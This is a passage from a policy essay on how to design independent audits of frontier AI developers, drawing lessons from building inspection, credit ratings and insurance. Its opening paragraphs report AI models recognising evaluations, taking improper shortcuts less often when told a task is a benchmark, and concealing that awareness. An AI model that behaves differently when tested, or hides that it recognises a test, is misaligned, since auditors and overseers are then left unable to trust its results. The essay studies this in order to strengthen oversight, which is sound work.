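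Cars are a closer parallel to AI than buildings are. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Its engineers had written the software to do this, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its test results may therefore mislead an auditor even when both the developer and the auditor are honest.

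A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tries to measure whether this awareness affects behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of a recent model, signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a choice it made, up from 36% for an earlier model. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

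A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model that it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on one task, a new Anthropic model took an improper shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when its instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

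A model's written output may not show that it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, cites tests in which an earlier model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) accepts that such awareness undermines evidence from evaluations, and expects it to become harder to detect as models improve.

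Back-checks are less useful for AI than for buildings because a model may behave differently when it can detect a test. A second team that repeats the test may get the same misleading result, which would show that the first auditor reported truthfully but not that the model is safe. An unannounced visit catches a builder who tidies up for inspections. The nearest equivalent for AI is evidence from ordinary use, which the developer holds and which arrives only after people have started relying on the model.

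### Losses that no insurer could pay

AI harms range from a chatbot's wrong answer to a catastrophe, and insurers can insure only part of that range. Weil notes that the German insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018 and insurers at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic.

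Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and to replace auditors with insurers, who would pay for their own misjudgements. Insurers have little data on AI losses, but Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any loss history. They could base the premium on a model's computing power, its test results and how the developer releases it, and charge more when the evidence is unclear. Policies would last a year, and a major new training run would prompt a new assessment. This arrangement would deal with changes after the audit better than a yearly report does.

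Weil acknowledges that the plan could not cover the largest losses. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much. The federal scheme that shares terrorism losses with insurers caps payments at $100 billion a year, or 1/160 of that amount. An insurer that could never pay for such a disaster has no more reason than a paid auditor to estimate the disaster's probability carefully. The cost of the worst building defects may also exceed a certifier's insurance, as it did in Queenstown, but the council there could spread the bill over thirty years.

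For these extreme risks, Weil suggests public oversight and a rule that every frontier developer pay a share of the costs of any catastrophe one of them causes. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, which gives each firm a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Weil also argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as stronger containment during tests, reduce the larger risks too. This is plausible for a model that breaks out of a test environment, but less convincing for one that helps someone make a pathogen, because the insurer may not see any smaller claims first.

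Having few buyers would also be a problem for insurers. If five developers bought nearly all the cover, an insurer that demanded costly safeguards could lose a fifth of its market by driving one of them away. It would lose that premium this year, while the losses from underpricing would come later. The NHBC faced much the same conflict in England.

### Where AI should be easier to check

Having so few AI developers makes each one a valuable client for auditors, but it also makes the developers easier to supervise. New South Wales has tens of thousands of houses and flats to oversee, while the Illinois audit rule will cover only a handful of companies, so a supervisor could feasibly repeat every audit. The table holds the expected cost of an honest fail at $2 million and shows how the penalty needed to deter a false pass falls as the chance of punishment rises.

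| Chance that a false pass brings punishment | Penalty needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million |
| 10% | $20 million |
| 20% | $10 million |
| 50% | $4 million |

About six people could assess ten developers in a year if each study were the size of METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. But a full audit would take much longer, and the supervisor would need the same confidential access as the first auditor.

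National borders also limit this advantage. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and both China and the United States restrict foreign access to sensitive AI systems and data. An American supervisor could therefore know American developers thoroughly but learn little about developers elsewhere.

A second advantage is that a developer can keep a copy of a model and let another team run the same test years later, whereas a finished building can't be returned to an earlier stage of construction. The Frontier Model Forum says such repeats have exposed mistakes in the original testing and results that depended on small changes in wording. But the second team needs a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the first test, which are often hard to get. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so a fair comparison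 needs many runs of each test, and auditors would have to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as an error.

Money should be less of a constraint for AI auditing than for building inspection. Türkiye charges about 1.43% of a building's construction cost for inspection. At 1.43% of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay $143 million a year, more than the £66 million in annual funding that Brundage and colleagues report for AISI. They think even a small levy on the industry could pay for far more auditing. Developers would have little reason to choose auditors by price, the kind of competition that makes building inspections less thorough.

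AI developers would have a strong reason to want a quick and favourable audit. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a month's delay would cost about $170 million in revenue, so a developer could gain far more from a lenient auditor than from a cheap one.

Developers may also want a credible audit for their own purposes. Brundage and colleagues expect it to reassure investors, government agencies and business customers who cannot test a model themselves, much as standard assurance reports helped companies to trust cloud computing. An AI developer keeps running its product after the sale, so in this respect it is closer to a hospital commissioning a building for its own use than to a developer building flats to sell.

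That interest covers only some of the risks. A bank buying an AI service will ask whether the model leaks its data, and may pay more for a trustworthy answer. It has much less reason to pay for proof that the model would not help a stranger attack a water company. Commercial demand will therefore probably produce stricter audits of security and reliability than of catastrophic misuse.

### Do other industries teach more?

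Financial auditing is the most obvious alternative to building inspection as a comparison for AI certification, because company auditors also read confidential records and publish a conclusion. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a group that campaigns for private AI verifiers, emphasises that investors could rely on that conclusion only once much else was in place. The United States developed common accounting rules, licences for accountants and a public body to oversee auditors over several decades, partly in response to scandals such as Enron. Work on equivalents for AI auditing has hardly begun.

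Aviation shows the danger of letting a company's own staff do the regulator's checking. Forum AI recounts that the US aviation regulator had allowed Boeing employees to act as its representatives, and two crashes of the 737 MAX then killed 346 people. AI audits could carry a similar danger if auditors mostly review tests that the developer designed and ran.

Credit ratings may be the closest match for the AI certification market. Weil recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, companies issuing securities shopped for favourable ratings, which pushed competing agencies towards leniency. Rating agencies also had to judge the chance of rare events, and a bad judgement could look sound for years. Both problems apply to AI auditors, but less to a building inspector checking whether a fire door closes.

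Researchers have also compared AI audits with factory inspections. *Outsider Oversight* warns that auditing a large technology platform can be as complicated as searching for human rights abuses along a supply chain, and that companies in such fields have compromised auditors by selecting and paying them.

Building inspection offers more evidence than financial audit or credit ratings on how to choose an auditor, because governments have tried several methods, including open competition in New South Wales, a queue in Türkiye and a single public regulator for England's tall blocks. Financial audit is a better guide to handling secrets, and credit ratings are a better guide to a market with few large clients, but in both industries the inspected company has usually continued to choose its inspector.

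## Which rules would keep an AI audit market from repeating these failures?

Governments have tried or proposed eleven kinds of rule to fix private inspection, and legislators could apply each to AI audits. Most of these rules change a term in the honest-reporting condition, pL ≥ qV. The evidence for them ranges from a randomised experiment to argument alone.

### Who picks the auditor and who pays

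Independent assignment lowers q, which addresses the main failure in New South Wales and England, where builders could take their work to a more lenient inspector. An experiment in Gujarat supports this rule, though it tested assignment together with other changes, and Türkiye has shown that a government can assign inspectors nationwide. The drawback is that careful auditors win no extra work and some assignments will be poor matches.

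FAS, an American science policy group, has promoted a clearinghouse that would assign AI auditors neutrally. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed plan in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they have a stake in the idea. Under their plan, auditors would bid for each job by submitting a plan of work, and a committee would choose among them by published criteria. The developer could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it could not pick the replacement. Bidding rewards good auditors, but it also gives the committee discretion that developers may try to influence. Choosing at random among qualified firms would reduce that risk.

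Setting audit fees by rule and paying them from a common pool addresses a different failure, which is fees too low to fund thorough audits. In England, private firms could win work by charging less and visiting less often, and in Gujarat the usual fee did not cover the cost of a proper audit. A fixed fee can cover that cost, a factor the honest-reporting condition leaves out. The pool also gives the client less control over the auditor's income. The evidence comes from the same experiment and has the same limitation.

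A pool has to be compulsory to last. Kalkar and colleagues point to American drug companies, which since 1992 have had to pay fees that fund the government's review of their products. They contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan for AI, the pool would pay auditors as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

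Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for new funding because many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they examine. At least one of those companies, Anthropic, appears to agree. Its policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for auditors, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Brundage and colleagues also list payment by insurers or business customers as possibilities. They recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on any of them, but want to see progress by the end of 2026.

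Limits on dismissing auditors matter most if developers continue to choose their own. In New South Wales an applicant could replace a certifier partway through a project, and the Australian Building Codes Board proposed requiring government consent for such a change. This rule would protect an auditor only during the current job. Nobody seems to have measured its effect, so the case for it rests mainly on argument. It could also trap a developer with a slow or incompetent auditor unless an official can approve a change for good reason.

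AI audits happen every year, so a developer can get rid of an auditor by not renewing the contract. A fixed, non-renewable term of, say, three years would prevent that. But Gujarat's old rules had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common. An auditor who can't keep one client may still want a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

### Where the report goes and what it can stop

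Sending the full report straight to a regulator addresses the complaint in England that private inspectors delay telling the council about problems. It also raises p, because officials can compare reports, notice thin ones and decide which to check. Reforms in New South Wales offer some support, since the regulator there gained influence once it could inspect flats itself and block the certificate.

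The main drawback of giving regulators full audit reports is the risk of leaks. Kalkar and colleagues would give the complete report to the developer and the oversight body, relevant parts to people settling a dispute, and a standard summary to the public. Brundage and colleagues would send regulators the full report only "in some cases". But a regulator with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, for example, could have asked a second team to check METR's estimate.

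A duty to escalate problems, backed by a power to halt work, addresses a gap in the English system, where an inspector must hand back a project before anyone can take formal action. The Codes Board also wanted private surveyors to be able to order builders to stop work, with a government body taking over if the builder refused. This rule limits the harm from defects that someone has already found, but it does little for p and can raise q if the developer chooses the auditor. The evidence comes from reforms such as New South Wales's.

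A mistaken halt could cost an AI developer tens of millions of dollars, so it makes sense to require the auditor to report a serious danger within a fixed time but let a public official decide whether to stop anything. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That may be a reasonable threshold for a halt, but an auditor should have to report much smaller dangers, since a fault found early may not yet look catastrophic.

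### What every audit must cover

A required minimum scope for audits stops auditors from competing by doing less. It changes none of the four terms, but it addresses cases like the English house that an inspector visited only at the end. The record of reform is discouraging, since some certifiers in New South Wales relied on photographs for their required inspections. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar problem in AI, where companies may learn to satisfy a measure without reducing the underlying risk.

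The rule for AI should therefore set the questions an audit must answer and let the auditor choose the tests. It might require every audit to cover models that only staff use, each model's behavior with its safeguards removed, and the company's protections against model theft. Kalkar and colleagues would have the auditor record its methods before testing and justify any later change. They would also let the auditor conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a developer could not pass by withholding documents. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

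Manheim and colleagues propose audit standards boards, standing bodies that would keep revising audit methods, because a fixed standard for such a young technology would soon be out of date. *Outsider Oversight* suggests that a board could also discipline auditors, require companies to rotate auditors, and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues model their version on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. An AI equivalent would inspect auditors' work, withdraw their credentials and write standards for the government to approve. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the government, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Kalkar and colleagues would give standard-setting and enforcement to separate bodies, so that neither enforces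 rules it wrote.

The case for standards boards rests on argument and the example of finance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that independent bodies had already written several sets of criteria for AI audits, but industry had not widely adopted them. A board would therefore have more effect if a licence or legal duty depended on its standards.

### Checking the auditor's work

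Back-checks would address the failure in New South Wales, where the regulator went some years without auditing any certifiers. They raise p, and the penalties attached to them raise L. They were part of the Gujarat package, and the rest of it would probably not have worked without them. Repeating one audit in five adds about a fifth to the total cost of auditing.

A second team could check an AI audit by rerunning a sample of tests on a saved copy of the model, rereading the evidence and interviewing some of the same staff. Kalkar and colleagues propose choosing some audits for this review at random, some because the stakes are high and some because of credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the work at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments.

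A repeated test may still miss a fault if the model recognises both tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which sometimes slip a prepared sample into an analyst's ordinary work. An AI supervisor could similarly give auditors a model with a deliberately hidden fault. Because the supervisor already knows what the fault is, this would test the auditor's skill as well as its honesty.

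### Consulting, shares and job moves

An auditor has more to lose from a harsh report if it also sells other services to the company it audits. The NHBC was in this position because it sold warranties to the English builders it inspected. Banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit reduces this potential loss (V). Limits on staff moves address a similar conflict of interest for employees who hope to be hired by the company they are auditing.

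Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditor independence. An auditor's pay would never depend on its findings. Lead auditors would own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Audit firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue. People moving between auditors and developers would observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to find an auditor that accepts less access or weaker reporting rights.

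Some of these safeguards are hard to apply in such a small market. Other industries often treat a client that provides 10 or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm whose only work was auditing five frontier developers equally would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. A long cooling-off period could also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, so Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead.

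The evidence for these rules is mixed, since Chile's vehicle inspectors became more lenient under competition even though they could not sell repairs. Brundage and colleagues recognise the same problem in AI, where an auditor paid a flat fee may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report. Their safeguards make each client less valuable to the auditor, but clients can still switch auditors unless someone else makes the selection.

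### Why disclosing conflicts is not enough

The easiest safeguard is to require auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest, which many do not do. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed AI evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts and access to the model.

Fuller disclosure would barely change the honest-reporting condition. An auditor that hopes to earn $5 million from a developer will still hope to earn it after disclosing the relationship. The developer already knows about the relationship and may see it as an advantage. Readers who dislike it can distrust the report, but they cannot appoint a different auditor or find out what this one missed.

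Legal minimums can also become the norm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* makes this point about New York City's audits of hiring software, where auditors have an incentive to be only as independent as the law requires. A firm that turned down consulting work the law allowed would lose that income to competitors.

Disclosure helps when someone can act on it. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays the auditor. A body that assigns auditors also needs a register of their conflicts of interest to know which auditors to exclude.

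### Licences, insurance and a public fallback

Licensing raises L by giving an auditor something valuable to lose. It achieved little in Australia, where regulators hardly ever used their licensing powers, and New York's vehicle tests showed signs of leniency even though the state did revoke licences. The reform record therefore supports licensing only where someone is looking for bad work. Licensing can also keep out new auditors, so Kalkar and colleagues would license firms for particular kinds of work and adjust the paperwork to each firm's size.

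American states have begun with voluntary schemes. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets organisations seek official designation as AI verifiers but does not require developers to use them. A companion law will require AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. These laws could give Illinois developers a list of credible firms, but a firm that loses a voluntary designation may still find clients.

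Compulsory liability insurance addresses the problem of builders and certifiers who had no money when owners sued. It may raise L, but it can also protect careless auditors from the consequences. The evidence from New Zealand and Australia is discouraging, because insurers there stopped covering careful and careless inspectors alike. NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, suggests that a healthy market may need both liability for auditors and legal protection for independent researchers.

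Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, which have much less money than developers, may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if one mistake could bankrupt them. They would protect auditors who follow good practice in good faith from liability, as long as the developer or the auditor remains responsible. A modest compulsory insurance policy that covers ordinary negligence but not catastrophes could be compatible with this protection if the auditor had to pay the first part of any claim.

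When private inspectors in England and the Netherlands closed or were suspended, projects were left in trouble. A public body able to take over would address this problem. It would also make L more credible, because a regulator could suspend an auditor without leaving its clients with no one to turn to. The English and Dutch cases are good evidence of the need but do not show that any particular solution works. The Building Control Independent Panel wants its new public bodies to act as the last resort and to keep fee income for their own work. For AI, a government institute could fill this role, but it would have to pay skilled staff even in years when no auditor failed.

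### How the Illinois act scores

The table gives the Illinois act one point for each rule it contains and half a point for each rule whose problem it only partly addresses.

| Rule | What the act provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment | The developer selects the auditor | 0 |
| Set fees paid through a pool | The developer pays directly, but not according to the result | ½ |
| Limits on dismissal | None | 0 |
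| Full report straight to the regulator | The developer sends a redacted copy | 0 |
| Duty to escalate and power to halt | None for the auditor or based on the audit | 0 |
| Minimum scope | Set subjects, but the developer decides what to promise on each | ½ |
| Back-checks with penalties | None | 0 |
| Bans on consulting, limits on staff moves | Bans financial interests; auditors disclose staff conflicts | ½ |
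| Licensing and discipline | Auditors must be competent, but nobody licenses them | ½ |
| Liability cover | None required | 0 |
| Public body able to take over | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2 out of 11** |

The rules do not matter equally, so the total is only a rough guide. The act is also a first attempt, in a state that had no such audits before. But it gets partial scores only on rules about the auditor's character, pay and subject matter. It does not make an honest auditor less likely to lose the client or a dishonest one more likely to get caught.

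The Illinois General Assembly already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act. Legislators could fairly easily widen that charge to cover the audits, and the state would then pay the auditors.

### The main objections

Developers can reasonably object that there are too few competent auditors to assign. A shortage makes random assignment riskier, because a draw could send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. But letting developers choose their auditors would not create more experts, and the richest or quickest developers would hire them first. Brundage and colleagues propose letting firms combine under one lead auditor and training academic researchers to do some of the work. An assigning body could also begin with the few largest developers and add others as the supply of auditors grows.

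A small profession has another weakness that assignment cannot fix. Kalkar and colleagues report concerns that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Auditors with the same training may all overlook the same problem. Audit teams need people from outside that circle, such as hospital safety specialists or fraud investigators, even if those people need help with the technical work.

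Secrecy is a serious concern because a thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Auditors can usually work on the developer's machines without taking a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest company-issued devices, supervised rooms and dividing sensitive material among several auditors. Technology that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets has so far worked only on small systems not in commercial use.

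*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which outsiders get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. METR piloted it in March 2026. Embedded auditors can see much without taking files away, but they may start to think like colleagues. How auditors are assigned and rotated therefore matters more as their access deepens.

A developer could also use security as an excuse to reject an auditor it did not choose. To prevent this, the public body should carry out the background checks. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a developer that objects to a request for information would have to offer an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make the final decision.

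Delay is the best-supported objection, given the long waits at England's new regulator for tall buildings. An annual AI audit avoids most of this delay if developers can release models while it continues, but the auditor then loses the leverage a certifier has over a building that can't open without approval. A short deadline for each decision to halt a model would limit the harm from a mistake. Automatic approval after the deadline would be dangerous, because an overworked regulator would approve the hardest cases by default.

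The developers that fund the body that assigns auditors could gain influence over it. With only five or so developers paying, each would have the money and motive to lobby. Brundage and colleagues want many board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and would let several governments appoint and remove them. Kalkar and colleagues would keep both developers and auditors out of the fund's governance. Assigning auditors by public random draw protects developers too, because a hostile government could not choose a critic to audit a company it disliked.

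A single public auditor would remove client choice completely, but it would create other problems. Kensington and Chelsea's council checked its own tower badly, Scottish councils missed faulty school walls, and English councils struggle to match private salaries. A government that uses AI for defence may also dislike a report that delays a useful model. With only one auditor, there would be no other auditor's reports to reveal its mistakes. Public staff are therefore more useful for rechecking audits and as emergency replacements, with someone outside their organisation reviewing their work too.

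### One year with five developers and four auditors

Suppose a state has five large developers, A to E, and four licensed auditors, W to Z. In January a public body collects 0.02% of each developer's revenue, $18 million in total. It sets aside $11 million for audits, $3 million for a back-check and $4 million for its own staff. The fee for each audit is between $1 million and $3 million, consistent with Brundage and colleagues' very uncertain estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost $1 million or more.

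In February the body removes auditors who are unsuitable or have conflicts of interest, then draws at random from the rest. No auditor may take more than two of the five audits.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Levy | Audit fee | Auditor excluded | Auditor drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $8 million | $3 million | W sold A security advice last year | Y |
| B | $30 billion | $6 million | $3 million | X's lead auditor recently left B | Z |
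| C | $15 billion | $3 million | $2 million | Y's director is married to a C shareholder | X |
| D | $4 billion | $0.8 million | $2 million | Z lacks the biologists this audit needs | W |
| E | $1 billion | $0.2 million | $1 million | None | X |

Each auditor files its plan before testing begins, and each developer saves a copy of the model and the test records. In April, Y discovers that some of A's staff are using a version of the model with its monitoring switched off. Y must tell A and the public body within 72 hours. Officials see no immediate danger, so they give A a week to restore the monitoring instead of halting the model. In June, C releases an updated model, and X checks which of its earlier findings still hold.

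At the end of July, the developers and the public body receive the full reports at the same time. The developers can request redactions, but the body decides which to grant and publishes the rest within 30 days. In August, it randomly selects B's audit from the five for a back-check. W does the back-check using Z's plan and evidence, but does not see Z's conclusions until it has reached its own.

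Suppose W finds that Z never tested the safeguards on B's internal model, although Z's plan included that test. Z gets a chance to respond, then has to return its fee and do no audits for the next two years. The other three auditors can still cover all five developers, since each may take two. If Z had closed during an audit, the public body's staff would have finished it using Z's records.

Whether one back-check a year is enough depends on what an auditor could gain from a bad audit. The four auditors each earn an average of $2.75 million a year from the pool. If a fifth of that is profit, a two-year suspension costs an auditor $1.1 million, and returning an average fee of $2.2 million brings the total penalty, L, to $3.3 million. One audit in five is drawn, so if a back-check catches 60% of bad audits, the chance of catching any one of them, p, is 12% and the expected penalty is $396,000.

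Even when auditors are assigned, a harsh report might cost the auditor a little, perhaps if the developer complains to the licensing body. Suppose that cost is $100,000, and that skipping much of the work might save the auditor $500,000. If developers chose their auditors, an honest fail would cost the auditor $2 million on average, as in the earlier example of a specialist AI auditor.

| Audits back-checked each year | Expected penalty | Deters a false pass under assignment? | Deters skipped work? | Deters a false pass under client choice? |
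|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | $396,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Two of five | $792,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All five | $1,980,000 | Yes | Yes | No, but nearly |

With these invented figures, back-checking one audit in five would deter lying but not laziness. Back-checking a second would cost about $2.2 million more and deter both. Back-checking all five would raise the levy only to about 0.03% of revenue, so the supply of skilled people would limit back-checks sooner than money would. A cheap review of every auditor's time sheets and test logs could also catch much of the skipped work.

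### Which rules to adopt first

The ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each rule, not how easily a legislature could pass it. The first three share a rank because the Gujarat experiment tested them together.

| Rank | Rule | Best support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Back-checks with penalties | Experiment | Saved evidence and clear standards |
| 1= | Independent assignment | Experiment | Back-checks, or auditors may do too little |
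| 1= | Set fees paid through a pool | Experiment | A compulsory levy |
| 4 | Duty to escalate and power to halt | Reform record | A regulator with the staff to act |
| 5 | Full report straight to the regulator | Reform record | Secure handling |
| 6 | Public body able to take over | Failures where it was missing | Steady funding |
| 7 | Licensing and discipline | Mixed reform record | Back-checks and a public fallback |
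| 8 | Bans on consulting, limits on staff moves | Mixed evidence | Assignment, to remove the pull of repeat work |
| 9 | Minimum scope | Mixed reform record | Back-checks and a standards board |
| 10 | Limits on dismissal | Argument | Fixed terms, if developers still choose |
| 11 | Liability cover | Discouraging record | Losses that someone can trace to the auditor |

A low-ranked rule can still be useful. A minimum audit scope has a weak record, but it belongs in the first law because a back-checker cannot say that an auditor missed something unless the auditor was required to examine it. Limits on dismissal add little once a public body assigns the auditor.

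Legislators who insist on letting developers choose their auditors could still back-check every audit, send full reports to the regulator and forbid developers to replace their auditors without permission. They would need much heavier penalties than the worked example assumes, because auditors would still compete for the approval of the companies they audit. Small audit firms may be unable to pay such penalties, so the main threat to them would be losing their licences, and regulators in Australia and Chile seldom took licences away.
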